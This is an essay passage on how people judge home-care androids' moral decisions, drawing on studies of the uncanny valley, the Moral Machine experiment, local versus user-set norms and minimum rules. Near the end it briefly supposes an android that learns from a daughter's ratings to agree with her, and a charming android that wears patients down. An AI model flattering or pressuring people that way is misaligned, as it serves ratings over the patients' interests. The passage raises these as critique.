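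People can consistently hold robots and nurses to different norms. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), point out that people use cues such as place, time of day, role and relationship to tell which norms apply. For example, a nurse may ask about a patient's bowels, but a neighbour may not. An android in the home could have its own role, with duties that only partly overlap with a nurse's.

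This affects how a company should train the android. An android that copies nurses will learn the norms for nurses. The company would do better to ask nurses and patients what they would want an android to do in the same situation. In the case of forced medication, their answer might differ from the norm for nurses.

### A face that is almost human

The robot in the mining story had no face, and participants had to imagine one. An android's face may change how people judge it. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human. Liking then falls sharply and recovers only as the likeness becomes nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

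Researchers still don't know what causes the effect. Laakasuo and colleagues think the most probable explanation is that the brain struggles to categorise an almost familiar thing, and that this effort is unpleasant. Others have suggested that almost familiar faces resemble signs of disease or remind people of death.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues added pictures to their dilemma. When the robot looked mechanical, people again blamed it more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person, the reverse of how they judged a human. When it looked humanoid, this difference disappeared. So people may apply human norms more to androids than to robots in general, and experiments on faceless robots may be a poor guide to how people judge androids.

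People don't necessarily judge a robot more favourably for looking more human. Laakasuo and colleagues showed participants a picture of one of four decision-makers: a man, Honda's white plastic robot Asimo, the robot Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. They ran the experiment first with 150 people in a public library in Finland, then with 398 people online. Both times, people rated decisions by Sonny and iClooney as less moral than the same decisions by the man and Asimo.

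The average difference was about 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 points online, on a seven-point scale. Online, the robot's decision made a difference of 1.1 points, so it mattered more than the robot's appearance. People also rated iClooney's decisions about the same as Sonny's, though earlier participants had found iClooney much creepier. Perhaps creepiness had little effect, and people reacted to not knowing whether they were looking at a person or a machine.

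The two teams' results seem to conflict, since a humanlike appearance led people to judge a robot as they would a human in one case and to think less of its decisions in the other. A later talk by Malle, reported in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), suggests a possible reason. He argues that human likeness has three dimensions: the body and limbs, the features of the face, and the surface look, such as skin and eyelashes. A robot with a head and arms but a plastic shell is humanlike in a different way from one with realistic skin. An android is meant to be humanlike in all three, so it is the robot most likely to pass for human and also the most likely to look subtly wrong.

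*Robots should be seen and not heard* (Letheren, 2021) reports an online experiment with 953 responses, in which consumers preferred more humanlike robots for the home. They also preferred robots that offered a moderate to high amount of social interaction, though only some liked a robot more when it could hold a conversation. The participants were responding to written scenarios, and they may find a humanlike face less pleasant in their home than in a description.

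A single score from "dislike" to "like" can also hide what people think. Someone who finds an android useful but creepy may choose the middle of the scale, and so may someone who has no opinion. Changing the android's face might lead the first person to accept it but make no difference to the second. A company that wanted to know why people refuse its android would have to ask separately about its usefulness, looks and conduct.

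The woman's shame gives her a reason to prefer a machine, because customers expect to feel less embarrassed in front of a service robot than in front of human staff. But she might admit to a plastic robot that she fell and still hesitate to tell an android whose eyes follow her across the room. If so, a realistic face would make the android less useful, because she would be less candid with it.

### Whose norms count

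These experiments average their participants' answers, so they are little help in deciding what an android should do where people disagree. The largest collection of such disagreements is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in Nature in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The team collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

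Across the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues sorted the countries they could compare into three broad groups, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. In countries with more economic inequality, people tended to favour characters of high status more strongly. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

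The sample was very large but not representative. People chose to visit the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Very few could have been as old as the typical patient of a home-care android, which matters because some scenarios involved sacrificing older people. Participants also had to choose between two groups of victims, with every death treated as certain, so the experiment couldn't show how many people would rather not choose by age or status at all. And how people in a country judge a brake failure may not predict how they judge an android telling a daughter about her parent's fall. The experiment is good evidence that moral preferences differ between countries, but its results aren't suitable for manufacturers to program directly into androids.

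A manufacturer could respond to such differences by making the android follow local norms, so that it behaves differently in Osaka than in Oslo, as a visiting nurse might. Malle and Scheutz thought that a robot could learn to recognise which norms apply, especially in a limited setting such as care for elderly people at home. They also noted that people keep adjusting their norms by watching what others expect and punish, so local norms set at the factory would go out of date.

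An average also hides disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of patients in a country want their families to know about a fall. An android that followed the majority would go against the wishes of the other 40 per cent, although it could have asked them. Local norms can be unjust too. If people in an unequal country think the rich deserve more consideration, that doesn't justify a hospital's android visiting the private rooms first.

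The company could instead let users choose their own settings. This suits decisions that mainly affect the person choosing, such as whom the android may ring, but works badly when the choice can harm other people. Bigman and Gray describe research by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people wanted driverless cars to save as many lives as possible, but wanted a car they were riding in to save them. If every owner could choose, many might pick a car that puts its passengers first, even though they would not want other people to have one. In the home, the daughter may be paying for the android, and she could set it to report everything her mother says. So the company has to decide who counts as the user before it offers any settings.

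Shared minimum rules would apply whatever the country or the customer preferred. In 2017, for example, a German government commission said that driverless cars must not choose between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. Awad and colleagues point out that this rule conflicts with the widespread preference for sparing the young. Minimum rules exist partly to protect people against popular preferences, so this conflict is not a reason to abandon the rule. For the medicine round, a minimum rule might forbid giving a competent patient medicine in secret. But a rule that everyone could accept would probably be too general to decide whether the nurse should hear about the fall.

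The three approaches can work together if the company puts them in the right order. Minimum rules would come first, so that no customer could order the android to drug the tea. Within those rules, the patient's own instructions would settle matters that mainly concern her. Local norms would supply defaults for questions she hadn't considered, and the android would tell her those defaults. This still leaves cases in which her choice puts someone else at risk, such as when a neighbour who shares her gas supply smells a leak. Somebody has to decide those cases in advance, and patients and their families should have a say along with the engineers.

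### Accepted and right

Even if a company knew what people would accept, it wouldn't know whether they were right to accept it. In an experiment by Soderlund (2026), a service robot passed moral judgement on human behaviour. People rated the robot more highly when its judgement was similar to their own, partly because they saw it as more moral and trusted it more. But a robot that agrees with people is not necessarily wiser. A daughter who thinks her mother is being stubborn would probably trust an android that said so, and if the android learned from her ratings, it would soon say so more often.

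People can also reject a machine that would serve them better. Bigman and Gray told some participants that the medical computer's decisions turned out well 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the doctor. When people saw both figures and had to choose, 72 per cent picked the computer, up from 7 per cent when both had a success rate of 75 per cent. More than a quarter still wanted the doctor. They may have had a good reason, such as wanting someone who could answer for a mistake, but their choice would have raised the chance of a bad outcome from 5 to 25 per cent.

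When each participant judged only the doctor or only the computer, a success rate of 95 rather than 75 per cent made no significant difference to how acceptable they found either one. Overall, the doctor scored 2.94 for acceptability and the computer 2.49. Participants who judged the computer alone knew that doctors succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average, but without a direct choice to make, they gave the difference little weight. A family with an android is in much the same position, because it sees only that machine and not a comparison with a rival machine or with the nurses who used to visit.

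Sales and satisfaction scores are therefore poor measures of an android's moral behaviour. A company that looked only at renewals might keep a charming android that wears its patients down and withdraw an honest one whose questions lead to more phone calls and awkward conversations. To avoid this, the company could have inspectors judge a sample of each android's decisions without seeing its customer ratings, and interview patients without their relatives present.
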